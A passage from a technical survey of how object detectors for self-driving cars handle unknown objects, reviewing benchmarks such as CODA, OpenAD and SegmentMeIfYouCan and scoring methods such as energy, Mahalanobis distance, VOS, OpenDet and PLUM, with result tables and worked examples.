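| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 0.7–4.3% | 4% | 0.6–3.7% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS training | 6–7% | 0.4–5.4% | 6–7% | 0.0–5.9% |
| RT-DETR | 25–29% | 0.2–28.6% | 15–21% | 0.0–20.6% |

The ranges cover the different scoring methods. Without a scoring method, every boxed object would keep its known label, so Faster R-CNN or YOLOv8 would mislabel about one in 20 of these unknown objects and miss the rest. RT-DETR would mislabel more than a quarter of the unknown COCO objects.

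The "any box" columns also show the most that a scoring method can achieve. With one of the latent-space methods, Faster R-CNN reaches an AUROC of 97.7 on the Open Images photographs but correctly marks only 3.4% of their unknown objects. A better scoring method could add less than one percentage point, because the detector draws boxes on only about 4% of these objects.

Montoya and colleagues point out that a lower confidence threshold would raise this limit. It would also produce more false boxes. Even at the normal threshold, only 17% of the boxes that the same combination marked "unknown" matched a labelled unknown object. The true share may be higher, since annotators did not label everything in the photographs.

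RT-DETR appears to be much better at noticing unknown objects, but it had two advantages. Montoya and colleagues started from a version already trained on COCO, so it had learned to detect the COCO test classes before they retrained it on BDD100K with labels that left those classes out. RT-DETR also used a confidence threshold of 0.25, compared with the 0.40 that Lee and colleagues give for the benchmark's Faster R-CNN. The lower threshold may have let through more boxes. A fairer comparison would train every detector from the same starting point and allow each the same number of false boxes per image.

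### What the photographs leave out

Borrowed photographs must not contain objects from any known class, which excludes nearly every photograph of a street. For example, a photograph of a deer crossing a road cannot be used in the BDD100K test if it also shows a car, a pedestrian or a traffic sign. Few of the remaining photographs are taken from a moving vehicle, and many are close-ups of animals, food or furniture.

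When test images come from another collection, both the objects and the scenes are new to the detector, and this can distort the results in two ways. A scoring method may flag a box because the photograph doesn't look like a BDD100K image rather than because the object is unknown, which makes the method look better than it is. The detector may also miss an animal that it would have noticed on a road, because of the unusual viewpoint or indoor lighting.

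Some evidence suggests that scoring methods benefit from the change of scene. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi, who found that the advantage of VOS largely disappeared when known and unknown objects both came from COCO. In Lee and colleagues' tests on BDD100K, a version of PLUM that uses features from an early layer of the network reached an average AUROC of 89.6, slightly above the 87.6 for VOS. Features from that layer describe local patterns instead of whole objects. These patterns can come from the object itself, such as a zebra's stripes, but they can just as easily reflect the camera or the lighting.

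Lee and colleagues also checked whether the final version of PLUM was reacting to the scene. For each detected object, they placed a box of the same size elsewhere in the same image, where it did not overlap any detection. If PLUM can tell background boxes in BDD100K images from those in the borrowed photographs, it must be using something other than a detected object. On BDD100K, its AUROC for background boxes stayed within six points of 50, which is close to guessing. In the VOC version with Open Images photographs, it was 73.5.

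PLUM's good result on BDD100K therefore probably doesn't come only from recognising the scene. The check didn't cover the other methods in the table, and it doesn't remove differences in how the objects were photographed. Running the same detector and scoring method on COCO photographs of cars would be a useful addition. If the method flagged many of the cars as unknown, or if the detector missed them, the change of scene would explain part of the results for unknown objects too.

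These tests also differ from real roads because known and unknown objects never appear in the same image. This can reward choices that would be risky in traffic. Görnhardt and colleagues check each detection by using a second model to look for the predicted class in the same place. The method got its best benchmark results when the two boxes needed an IoU of only 0.1. On a road, a threshold that low could confirm a "horse" box on a deer because a real horse stands beside it. They therefore chose a stricter value of 0.2, which slightly lowered AUROC.

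The overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between known objects. With a single cut-off for all boxes, one of Lee's distance scores wrongly flagged 5% of known objects overall, but up to 37% in some groups defined by size and by contact with the edge of the image. The rates were highest for small boxes and boxes at the edge, which in driving can include distant pedestrians and cars passing close by. PLUM compares each box only with similar boxes, which lowered the highest rate in any group to about 6%.

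The largest gap is that Montoya and colleagues made no group of near objects for BDD100K. A detector might label a rickshaw a "car", or a wheelchair user a "pedestrian" or "bicycle". The VOC results suggest that detectors would mislabel such objects more often than the farther ones. The low nOSE values for YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN are therefore weak evidence that these detectors would avoid mislabelling the unfamiliar road users that most resemble familiar ones.

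## Tests with rare objects found on real roads

Borrowed photographs don't show ordinary traffic, so some research teams search driving recordings for rare objects and draw boxes around them. The best-known collection, *CODA* (2022), has 1,500 images with 5,937 boxed objects in 34 classes, including dogs, strollers, traffic cones and barriers.

### How the CODA team searched a million scenes

An object qualified for CODA if it was both risky and novel. It was risky if it blocked, or was about to block, a possible path of the car carrying the camera. It was novel if it fell outside the six classes of SODA10M or was an unusual example of one of them. More than 90% of the objects in CODA are from outside the six classes.

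The images come from KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes. KITTI and nuScenes already had labels for uncommon objects, so the team picked 309 and 134 images from them by hand. ONCE was too large for that, so the team built a pipeline to narrow it down:

1. A program deletes the lidar points at ground level and groups the rest into clusters. Two neighbouring points join the same cluster if they lie at similar distances, since a sudden jump in distance usually marks the edge of an object. The program then draws a box around each cluster in the camera image, skipping clusters that are very small or far away.
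2. A segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, marks background such as road, pavement, buildings and vegetation. The program drops any box with more than 45% of its area on background.
3. An ordinary detector, trained on millions of similar scenes, looks for common road users. The program drops any remaining box that overlaps one of these detections with an IoU above 0.25.
4. People inspect the scenes that still have a box, about 10% of the original million.

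The inspectors kept 1,057 scenes, or 0.1% of ONCE. Annotators then named the objects, corrected the boxes and added boxes around qualifying objects that the pipeline had missed. Two other annotators checked each person's work.

The pipeline also works as a detector. In the KITTI images, which were selected without it, it found 45% of large objects at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 8% for a Faster R-CNN. Many of the objects that camera detectors miss are therefore easy to find by their shape.

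### Recall on CODA

The team tested detectors trained on SODA10M, BDD100K and Waymo Open. The main measure was average recall, calculated without regard to the label on each box. A well-placed "pedestrian" box on a dog counts as a hit, so the score is closer to unknown detection recall than to unknown recall.

Precision would have made little sense as a metric because annotators boxed only the objects that were both risky and novel. If a detector correctly boxed ten parked cars, all ten boxes would count as false positives.

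| Detector | Training data | Average recall on its own dataset | Average recall on CODA | CODA, IoU of 0.5 only | CODA, at most ten boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 | 4.8 |
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 25.2 | 5.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 40.7 | 10.7 | 19.2 | 4.3 |
| Deformable DETR | BDD100K | 42.3 | 9.0 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 16.4 | 5.6 |

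The best average recall, 12.8%, can understate the share of objects that the detector responded to, because the average includes strict IoU thresholds. For example, a box on a stroller with an IoU of 0.72 counts as a detection at only five of the ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so the stroller adds only half a detection to the average. At the 0.5 threshold alone, the highest recall was 25%, so three in four objects still had no box with an IoU of at least 0.5. Recall at this threshold is probably more useful for a car that only has to avoid the stroller.

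Recall also depends on the number of boxes a detector draws. RetinaNet trained on SODA10M draws 86 boxes per image on average, and Cascade R-CNN, a refinement of Faster R-CNN, draws 21. RetinaNet has the higher average recall, 11.9% against 8.3%, but the two are level when each is limited to ten boxes per image. Ten is a tight limit because boxes around ordinary cars and pedestrians count toward it.

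Unknown classes explain only part of the drop in detectors' performance from their own datasets to CODA. CODA's images come from different cameras and countries, and even its objects from common classes are unusual. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K found only 27.5% of these common-class objects.

ORE, an open-world detector, was the only one tested that can mark a box "unknown". It did so for 3.4% of the novel-class objects, or 7.6% at an IoU of 0.5. Its overall recall of 8.3% suggests that it located more novel-class objects than it marked "unknown". If a tenth of CODA's objects belong to common classes, and ORE finds those at its reported rate of 18.5%, it would have put a fitting box, whatever the label, on about 7% of the novel-class objects. Roughly half of these would have had only a known label. According to the paper's appendix, the team used CODA to calibrate ORE's "unknown" label, which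 should have improved its results.

RetinaNet's higher score on novel classes when trained on BDD100K, 9.7%, isn't comparable with the other figures. CODA defines "novel" by SODA10M's class list, but BDD100K has labels for some of these classes, such as traffic signs, so they are known to that detector. The team also counted every box with one of BDD100K's extra labels as a "novel" prediction, so a traffic cone labelled "traffic light" counted as a success.

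### Objects chosen because a detector missed them

The third step of the pipeline removes boxes that a detector has already recognised, so an ONCE scene could enter CODA only if an ordinary detector had failed on something in it. Similar detectors should therefore do badly on those scenes, as RetinaNet trained on BDD100K does. Its average recall is 10.2% on the ONCE part and 12.8% on the whole of CODA, which implies about 20% on the hand-picked KITTI and nuScenes images. The filter may not explain the whole gap, since the parts also differ in their objects and cameras.

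The filter influenced the choice of scenes more than the choice of objects. With the team's settings, the pipeline proposes 1,522 boxes in the final ONCE images, but these images contain 4,413 labelled objects, so people must have added at least 2,891 of them. Most of CODA's objects are traffic cones and barriers, which often stand in rows, so one missed cone could bring a whole row into the dataset.

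CODA's filter removes any box that overlaps a known-class detection, even if that detection is wrong. If the detector labelled a cow a "car", the pipeline discarded the cow. The search therefore favours unknown objects that the detector missed over those it mislabelled, so CODA can't be used to determine which mistake is more common.

For these reasons, 12.8% is not an estimate of the share of rare objects a car would detect in ordinary driving. The 0.1% figure is better read as a lower bound on the share of scenes that contain a rare object, because the pipeline also rejected scenes in which the detector mislabelled the object or the lidar clusters didn't capture it.

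Comparisons between detectors are safer. The filter lowers the recall of Cascade R-CNN and Faster R-CNN about equally, even though the filter itself used the Cascade R-CNN design. With each of the three training datasets, both detectors' recall is 2.7 to 2.9 points lower on the ONCE part than on the whole of CODA.

### Newer models on CODA

By 2024, researchers were testing models trained on both images and text. *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts* (2024) compared several of them with a new system, VL-SAM:

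| Model | Average recall | Recall at an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 12.6 | 21.7 |
| YOLO-World | 16.1 | 26.2 |
| LLaVA-Grounding | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| VL-SAM | 40.1 | 90.1 |
| SAM, given the annotators' boxes | 54.1 | 94.1 |

VL-SAM combines two models without further training. A vision-language model lists the objects it finds in the image. VL-SAM then uses that model's attention weights to locate each named object and picks points there. SAM, a general segmentation model, outlines the objects at those points. The last row of the table shows roughly the best result possible with SAM, because its outlines don't always match the annotators' boxes even when it is given those boxes.

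Much of the apparent improvement from finding 25% of the objects to finding 90% comes from repetition. A single pass reached an average recall of 14.1%. Running the system on the four quarters of the image as well raised this to 27.3%, and also prompting the vision-language model with ten different questions raised it to 40.1%. Each repetition can add boxes, and wrong boxes don't lower recall. The paper acknowledges that VL-SAM is slow, produces boxes for objects that aren't there, and isn't ready for practical use.

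*MR-MLLM* (2024) reports an average recall of 55.1% for Grounding DINO on CODA, more than four times the 12.6% in the VL-SAM comparison and higher than VL-SAM's own score. With at most ten boxes per image, the figure falls to 19.0%. The number of boxes, the prompts and the model version could all contribute to the difference between the papers, so a CODA score for a text-prompted detector means little unless the paper states these settings.

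CODA has since grown to nearly 10,000 images. According to *RAC3* (2024), its successor CODA-LM has 9,768 images, 500 for testing and the rest for training and validation. It tests how well vision-language models describe the important things in a scene, describe particular rare objects and suggest how to drive. The scores are based on written answers, so they don't show how often a model would have drawn a box around the object.

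### OpenAD

For *OpenAD*, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Xia, Li and colleagues searched for rare objects with a multimodal language model instead of lidar. They note that lidar alone can't pick out a cable or a nail on the road surface, or a sign hanging flat against a wall.

The language model searched the validation and test images of Argoverse 2, KITTI, nuScenes, ONCE and Waymo Open and flagged scenes that appeared to contain something abnormal. People checked these scenes and drew boxes around the rare objects. The model then named the object in each box, and people checked the names. Xia and colleagues chose this model, InternVL 1.5, after testing three candidates on 30 difficult objects. It correctly named about 90% of the objects in the full set.

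The result is 2,000 scenes with 6,597 newly labelled rare objects and 13,164 common objects from the original annotations, in 206 classes. The rare objects include cement blocks, open manhole covers and strange versions of familiar things, such as a bicycle hanging from the back of a car.

OpenAD's search also biases its selection of scenes, but in the opposite direction to CODA's. It kept scenes that a language model had flagged as odd, whereas CODA's filter kept scenes on which a detector had failed. The search may have missed scenes with open manholes or fallen wires, because language models had trouble identifying these objects. For the same reason, OpenAD may be easier than ordinary roads for detectors built on similar language models.

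In OpenAD, a prediction must match an object in both position and name. The evaluator compares names by converting them into lists of numbers with CLIP's text encoder and measuring the similarity between the lists. Average precision covers IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and similarity thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Xia and colleagues also report average recall separately for classes that are and aren't in a detector's training labels, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9.

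The table shows results for two-dimensional boxes, with "known" and "unknown" defined by the nuScenes class list for every model:

| Model | Average precision | Recall in nuScenes scenes: known | Unknown | Recall in other scenes: known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DETR, trained on nuScenes | 16.2 | 45.4 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 8.5 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| YOLO-World v2 | 10.2 | 18.7 | 10.2 | 20.6 | 7.3 |
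| VL-SAM | 8.5 | 9.7 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| YOLO-World v2 and Co-DETR combined | 16.9 | 46.7 | 10.1 | 30.4 | 7.2 |

Co-DETR's zeros on OpenAD result from the scoring rules, which require a correct label as well as an accurate box. Co-DETR can only use the names in its class list, so a perfect box around a wheelchair user fails if the label is "pedestrian". The same box would count as a hit under CODA's rules. OpenAD's scores therefore show that a specialised detector can't name unknown objects, but not whether it draws boxes on them.

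The same rule helps explain why VL-SAM scores 40.1% on CODA but 5.4% on OpenAD's unknown objects. VL-SAM has to supply the right name as well as the box, and a near-synonym may not reach a similarity of 0.9.

The 10% recall of YOLO-World v2 may come mostly from objects whose names were in its prompt. Xia and colleagues gave the text-prompted detectors the common classes of all five datasets as prompts, plus "object that affects traffic" and "others". An object unknown to nuScenes was therefore named in the prompt if another of the five datasets had a class for it. Neither catch-all phrase is likely to be similar enough to a specific name such as "cement block".

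The team combined the two kinds of model by pooling their boxes and removing duplicates that overlapped and had similar names. The combination kept almost all of YOLO-World's recall on unknown objects and had slightly higher recall than Co-DETR on known ones. On their own, the text-prompted models had low precision, partly because they boxed the sky or drew separate boxes around parts of one object.

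The preprint *OpenAD* (2024) also discusses detectors that fit one dataset too closely. SparseBEV, which predicts three-dimensional boxes from camera images, found 61% of known objects in nuScenes scenes but 7% in scenes from the other datasets. Because a detector can miss so many familiar objects in new data, a low score on rare objects from a new city is weak evidence that rarity caused the failure.

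### Staged and pasted obstacles

Waiting for rare objects, such as a fallen mattress, to appear on the road is slow, so some teams place objects there themselves. The Lost and Found dataset (2016) shows small items that its makers placed in front of a car. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *OoDIS* that the dataset counted bicycles and children as unexpected objects, although they belong to ordinary classes in Cityscapes, the usual training set.

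Fishyscapes (2019) corrected this. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that the makers of Fishyscapes removed the sequences with bicycles or children and relabelled the rest in finer detail. They also built a second test, Fishyscapes Static, by pasting objects such as cows, sofas, boats and aeroplanes from VOC photographs into Cityscapes street scenes.

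*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) added two tests. The AnomalyTrack has 100 test photographs from the web that show animals, unusual vehicles and other unexpected objects of any size. The ObstacleTrack has 412 images of small objects on the road, 85 of them taken at night or in bad weather.

In these tests, a method gives every pixel an anomaly score, and the evaluator computes average precision over pixels. FPR95 is also defined differently here, as the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged as anomalous when the method detects 95% of anomalous pixels.

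Results have become very good. On the AnomalyTrack, a 2019 method that looked for differences between the photograph and a computer-generated copy had an average precision of 52.3. *LARAD* (2026) reports an average precision of 96.6 and an FPR95 of 2.5%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.8 and an FPR95 of 2.9% without additional training. On the ObstacleTrack, *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average precision of 94.5 and an FPR95 of 0.05%.

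An FPR95 of 2.5% still means many false alarms in a full image. If the image has a million normal pixels, 25,000 of them are wrongly flagged as unknown objects, enough to fill a square 158 pixels wide. An FPR95 of 0.05% would reduce that to 500 pixels, or a square about 22 pixels wide.

Fishyscapes Lost and Found is harder. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised average precision there from 46.0 to 69.5. Scores are lower partly because unexpected objects cover only 0.23% of the pixels, compared with 13.8% in the AnomalyTrack, according to *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. Suppose a method flags every anomalous pixel and 0.5% of the normal ones on both tests. Its precision would be 97% on the AnomalyTrack and 36% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

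The web photographs are subject to another selection effect. People tend to photograph and share an animal when it is close and easy to see, but a car travelling at speed has to detect it while it is still a few pixels tall in the camera image.

### Scoring pixels instead of boxes

When AUROC is computed over boxes, a method can improve its result by leaving out an object such as a camel. Pixel scoring prevents this because every pixel of the camel has an anomaly score.

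Large objects dominate pixel scores. If an image shows a cow covering 99,000 pixels and a tyre covering 1,000, a method that finds only the cow has a pixel recall of 99% but an object recall of 50%. Pixel scores also don't require a method to separate objects. One continuous patch over a flock of sheep can get a perfect score, even though a single box around the flock would match no individual sheep.

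To measure the difference, Nekrasov and colleagues gave every object in Fishyscapes Lost and Found and both SegmentMeIfYouCan tests its own outline and box. This split the AnomalyTrack's 262 connected regions into 739 separate objects. The table shows the pixel scores listed by Liu and colleagues beside the new object scores. UGainS uses SAM to turn anomaly scores from a pixel method called RbA into objects, so UGainS and RbA share a row.

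| Method and test | Average precision: pixels | Outlines | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly, AnomalyTrack | 88.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly, ObstacleTrack | 93.2 | 17.2 | 1.3 |
| RbA and UGainS, AnomalyTrack | 90.9 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| RbA and UGainS, ObstacleTrack | 91.8 | 27.2 | 8.1 |

Strict overlap thresholds account for only part of the drop. Even at an IoU threshold of 0.5, UGainS has a box average precision of 17.5 on the AnomalyTrack and 11.5 on the ObstacleTrack.

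Boxes can score far below outlines because a few stray pixels can stretch a box. Suppose a method outlines a parcel 40 pixels wide and 40 tall perfectly, but also marks ten loose pixels up to 40 pixels to its right. The outline's IoU is still 0.99. The box around all the marked pixels is twice as wide as the parcel, so its IoU is 0.5, and it fails nine of the ten thresholds. The loose pixels would hardly affect a planner that keeps the car away from every marked pixel, so the box score is harsher than driving requires.

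Small objects are a more serious weakness. Averaged over the three datasets, UGainS's average precision for outlines was 34.4 on objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels, but 8.5 on smaller ones. Its average recall for boxes was 41.5%, with about 12 predictions per image. *SAFe* (2026) reports both pixel and object scores, which makes this kind of weakness easier to see.

Liu and colleagues also show that relying on a box detector can make a pixel method less accurate. They took RPL, another pixel method, and treated everything outside Grounding DINO's boxes as normal. On ObstacleTrack, average precision fell from 96.9 to 77.1 and FPR95 rose from 0.09% to 15.3%. They attribute this to objects Grounding DINO missed and boxes it misplaced. Their full system trains the detector with additional uncertainty maps and uses its boxes only to adjust the anomaly threshold, which raised average precision to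 97.7.

Pasting has become more realistic as well. Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026), in *WayPOP*, inserted about 670 three-dimensional models of unexpected objects into Waymo video. Each object stays at a fixed place in the scene while the car drives past, and the team adjusted its lighting and let other objects hide it where necessary. The test scores whole objects by panoptic quality:

$$PQ = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{TP} IoU}{TP}}_{\text{quality of the outlines}} \times \underbrace{\frac{TP}{TP + \frac{1}{2}FP + \frac{1}{2}FN}}_{\text{F1 score for finding objects}}$$

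The best method for unknown objects, PoDS, scored 34.6 out of 100. Its outlines were good, with an average IoU of 0.80, but its F1 score for finding objects was only 43%. Four of the five text-prompted models scored 1.0 or less when Mohan and colleagues gave them general prompts such as "obstacle", "debris" and "road hazard". The fifth, ODISE, reached 30.9, but its score varied considerably with the wording.

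The comparison favours PoDS and the other methods built for unknown objects, because Mohan and colleagues trained them on Waymo images but used the text-prompted models without further training. Three of the four were also trained on street scenes with pasted COCO objects, so they may have learned to detect traces of editing. The fourth, U3HS, had no such training and scored 9.3. But U3HS was also by far the weakest method on the real objects in OoDIS, where the images were unedited.

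## Marking a detected box as unknown

The simplest way to add an "unknown" label to a detector is to run it as usual and then relabel the doubtful boxes. If the detector has labeled a deer "horse", this method can change the label to "unknown", but it can't add a box for a deer the detector missed. This limit is severe in driving, since a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K boxed only about one in 20 unknown objects in Montoya and colleagues' test.

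### Scores from the classifier's output

The oldest rule uses the detector's own confidence. The classifier computes a score s for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest of them:

$$MSP = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A low softmax probability suggests an unknown object. But softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, so a box with weak evidence for every class can still get a high probability. Faster R-CNN also discards boxes with low probabilities before the rule is applied. In the standard BDD100K test, every remaining box has a probability of at least 0.40, so the rule has a narrower range of values for separating known from unknown objects.

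The energy score uses the overall level of the scores as well:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

Energy is low when at least one class has a high score, so a low value means a confident prediction of a known class (*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, 2026). Some papers reverse the sign so that high values mean "known".

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, horse, cow and dog, and no background class:

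| Object in the box | Scores for horse, cow and dog | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in clear view | 9, 4, 2 | 0.99 | −9.0 |
| Half-hidden horse | 5, 3, 1 | 0.87 | −5.1 |
| Deer | 6, 4, 1 | 0.88 | −6.1 |
| Mattress | 2, −3, −5 | 0.99 | −2.0 |

The mattress has the same MSP as the clearly visible horse because the gaps between its scores are the same. Its energy is much higher, so the energy score can separate the two.

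### Keeping 95% of known objects

Engineers need a cut-off to turn a score into a decision, and they usually set it using only known objects. They run the detector on images held out of training, compute the energy of every box, and choose the value that 95% of the boxes fall below.

Suppose that value is −5.5. The rule then keeps the "horse" label on the clearly visible horse and correctly marks the mattress "unknown". It also marks the half-hidden horse "unknown". That horse is one of the 5% of known objects that the engineers accepted would be marked wrongly. The deer keeps its "horse" label because its energy of −6.1 is well within the range of real horses. The engineers could get the deer marked "unknown" by lowering the cut-off to −6.2, but if a fifth of the known objects have an energy above that, those would become "unknown" too.

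The cut-off is chosen without using unknown objects, so the 95% figure does not show how many of them the rule will catch.

### Distances in feature space

Both scores come from a classifier whose classes have no outer edge, so a deer with extreme features can score higher than a typical horse. Distance rules supply the missing edge by comparing a box's feature vector f with those of known objects. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far f lies from the average μ of the nearest class, taking into account how much the features normally vary:

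$$d(f) = \min_k\,(f-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu_k)$$

The matrix Σ describes that variation, and all classes normally share it. In the earlier example, one feature was for long legs and the other for a mane. A typical horse had the values 3 and 3, and the deer had 7 and 0. Suppose that among horses the leg feature has a standard deviation of 2, the mane feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The deer's distance is then (4/2)² + (3/0.5)² = 40, while a horse with equally long legs and a normal mane has a distance of only 4. The missing mane adds much more to the deer's distance than the long legs do because manes vary little among horses.

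A nearest-neighbour rule stores the features of many known objects and measures the distance to the k-th closest one:

$$d_k(f) = \lVert f - f_{(k)} \rVert$$

Comparing each box with stored examples makes no assumption about the shape of a class. For example, buses seen from the front and from the side may form two separate clusters, with an average that resembles neither. However, the system has to store the examples and search through them for every box.

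Lee and colleagues found that distances worked well on BDD100K. Nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 90.1 on the COCO photographs and the Mahalanobis distance 88.1, compared with 77.5 for the energy score. But when the detector was trained on VOC, the Mahalanobis distance fell to 58.0, not far above the 50 expected by chance. It also did worse on badly placed boxes, losing about 15 points on BDD100K when each edge was shifted at random by up to a quarter of the box's width or height. Montoya and colleagues likewise found no rule that was best for every detector in their comparison.

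All of these rules work on a finished detector and leave its boxes where they are, so whatever they gain is in sorting.

### Repeated passes with dropout

An early alternative was to run the detector several times and check whether its outputs agree. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* did this with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but leaving it on makes each pass slightly different.

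The method groups boxes from different passes if they overlap with an IoU of at least 0.95, then averages their class probabilities. It rejects a group if the entropy of the averages, q, is too high:

$$H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

Suppose one pass gives a deer 0.9 for horse and 0.1 for cow, and another gives 0.2 and 0.8. Each pass looks fairly confident, with entropies of 0.33 and 0.50. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, and their entropy is 0.69, almost the maximum for two classes.

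The team tested an SSD detector trained on COCO on 30,000 computer-generated indoor images. The ordinary detector made 18,331 open-set errors. With ten passes, errors fell to 8,225 at the same F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Applying the entropy test to a single ordinary pass cut errors to 12,638 with a slightly better F1 score, so more than half of the reduction did not require repeated passes.

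Repeated passes also find more objects. With 42 passes and the threshold that gave the best F1 score, recall on known objects rose from 16.5% to 27.8%. Open-set errors also rose, to 32,034, because the extra boxes covered unknown objects too.

Each pass took 0.05 seconds, so ten passes took half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres. Running 42 passes took 2.1 seconds, in which the car travels about 29 metres. The team suggested repeating only the layers after the first use of dropout, since the earlier layers give the same result every time.

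The method did poorly in a later comparison. When Han and colleagues rebuilt it on Faster R-CNN, it gave a known label to 12,868 unknown objects in one of their mixtures of VOC and COCO images. Ordinary Faster R-CNN made fewer such errors once they raised its confidence threshold to 0.1.

### VOS: training with artificial outliers

The energy of a deer may overlap with that of horses partly because ordinary training does not separate them. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) trains the detector to separate them without using any pictures of unknown objects. Du and colleagues create the outliers directly as feature vectors, which is much easier than generating realistic images.

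1. During training, the program keeps the features of the latest 1,000 objects of each known class. It fits a Gaussian, or bell-shaped distribution, to each class, with a separate average for each and a shared Σ.
2. It draws 10,000 random points from each Gaussian and keeps only the least likely one as an artificial outlier.
3. It computes the energy of the real objects and of the outliers. The formula is the one above, except that each class has a weight that the detector learns, because some classes are much more common than others.
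4. A small network φ converts the energy into a probability that the object is known:

$$p_{known} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varphi(E)}}$$

5. Training adds a penalty when this probability is low for a real object or high for an outlier:

$$L = -\,\text{mean}_{\,real} \log p_{known} \;-\; \text{mean}_{\,outliers} \log (1-p_{known})$$

Training still penalizes wrong classes and badly placed boxes, so the detector learns the energy boundary along with its normal task. After training, engineers choose the cut-off for this probability by the usual rule of keeping 95% of known objects.

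The outliers lie close to the known classes. A standard Faster R-CNN describes each region with 1,024 features, and in so many dimensions the least likely of 10,000 points is only about 8% farther from the centre of its class than a typical point. Outliers this close should produce a tight boundary, but they can't help with a deer whose features fall inside the horse cluster.

Du and colleagues compared several sources of outliers, using VOC as the known dataset and COCO photographs as the unknown one. Without training on outliers, the energy score had an AUROC of 83.7. Training with random noise as outliers raised it to 86.0, VOS to 88.7, and real photographs of other objects to 90.2. Noise therefore gave nearly half the improvement that VOS did. Using background regions from the training images as outliers, similar to what the open-world detector ORE does, reduced AUROC to 77.3.

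For a detector trained on BDD100K, VOS raised AUROC on the COCO photographs from 77.5 to 86.9, while average precision on known classes stayed at about 31. Using a newer network to extract image features lowered FPR95 further, from 44% to 37%, so progress in ordinary detection also helps identify unknown objects.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from better separating known from unknown objects among the detected boxes, since VOS training hardly increased the share of unknown objects that received a box in Montoya and colleagues' test. The fine-tuning by He and colleagues suppresses boxes on unknown objects, so it neither detects these objects nor marks them as unknown.

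### OpenDet: tight clusters and a learned "unknown"

OpenDet, a detector by Han and colleagues, adds an "unknown" class to its classifier and trains without labelled unknown objects.

The first part packs each known class more tightly, leaving more empty space between the classes. During training, an extra branch reduces each region to a vector z of 128 numbers. The program compares it with a memory M of up to 256 earlier examples per class:

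$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|M_{same}|}\sum_{j \in M_{same}} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in M_{other}} e^{z_i \cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

In this form of training, called contrastive learning, the penalty falls when z resembles examples of its own class and rises when it resembles examples of other classes. The constant τ controls how strongly the closest examples count. To avoid representing a class by near-copies of one object, the program picks examples that differ from those already in the memory. Engineers remove the extra branch after training.

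The second part teaches the classifier when to answer "unknown". With no examples of that class, OpenDet trains it to be the runner-up. For a region labelled "horse", the program leaves out the horse score and computes the probability of "unknown" among the remaining options:

$$p'_u = \frac{e^{s_u}}{\sum_{j \neq horse} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the full probabilities are 0.60 for horse, 0.20 for cow, 0.10 for background and 0.10 for "unknown". With horse removed, "unknown" has 0.10 of the remaining 0.40, or 0.25, and training increases this share. If the detector later sees a deer and gives it a lower horse score, "unknown" should rank next after horse, ahead of cow.

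Too large a penalty would make the program label real horses as unknown. The program therefore multiplies the penalty by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This weight is 0.24 for the uncertain horse above but 0.05 for one with a probability of 0.95. The program also applies the penalty only to the few regions with the least confident predictions. Without the weighting, average precision on known classes fell from 58.8 to 56.4.

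Han and colleagues tested each part on a mixture of VOC images and COCO photographs with 20 additional classes:

| Version | Unknown objects with a known label | Average precision, "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16,433 | 0 |
| Tighter clusters only | 15,162 | 0 |
| Learned "unknown" only | 12,018 | 14.3 |
| Both | 11,286 | 14.9 |

The learned "unknown" label accounts for most of OpenDet's improvement. The final count is 25% lower than an ordinary Faster R-CNN's, but only 5% lower than that detector's count with the higher threshold. The average precision for "unknown" is more convincing evidence, because a detector without that label scores zero at any threshold. However, Hosoya and colleagues' simple score-ratio rule later did slightly better than OpenDet on hidden vehicles.

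OpenDet can also find some objects that an ordinary detector would leave without a box. Its classifier chooses among all the proposed regions, and its training includes background regions so that it can recover unknown objects from among them. It still can't find an object, such as a deer, that the proposal stage missed. However, Han and colleagues noticed "unknown" boxes on parts of known objects, which the ordinary duplicate filter doesn't remove.

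### New scores on driving images

The best recent rule that uses only the detector itself is PLUM, from Lee and colleagues. It is a Mahalanobis distance with two changes.

The last layers of a detector serve only to separate and locate the known classes, so they may lose what distinguishes a deer from a horse. PLUM therefore takes its features from the layer just before these, averages them inside the box, and scales the resulting vector to a length of one.

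It then ranks the box against known objects of similar size, with separate groups for boxes that touch the edge of the image. If n known boxes belong to the same group, the final score is

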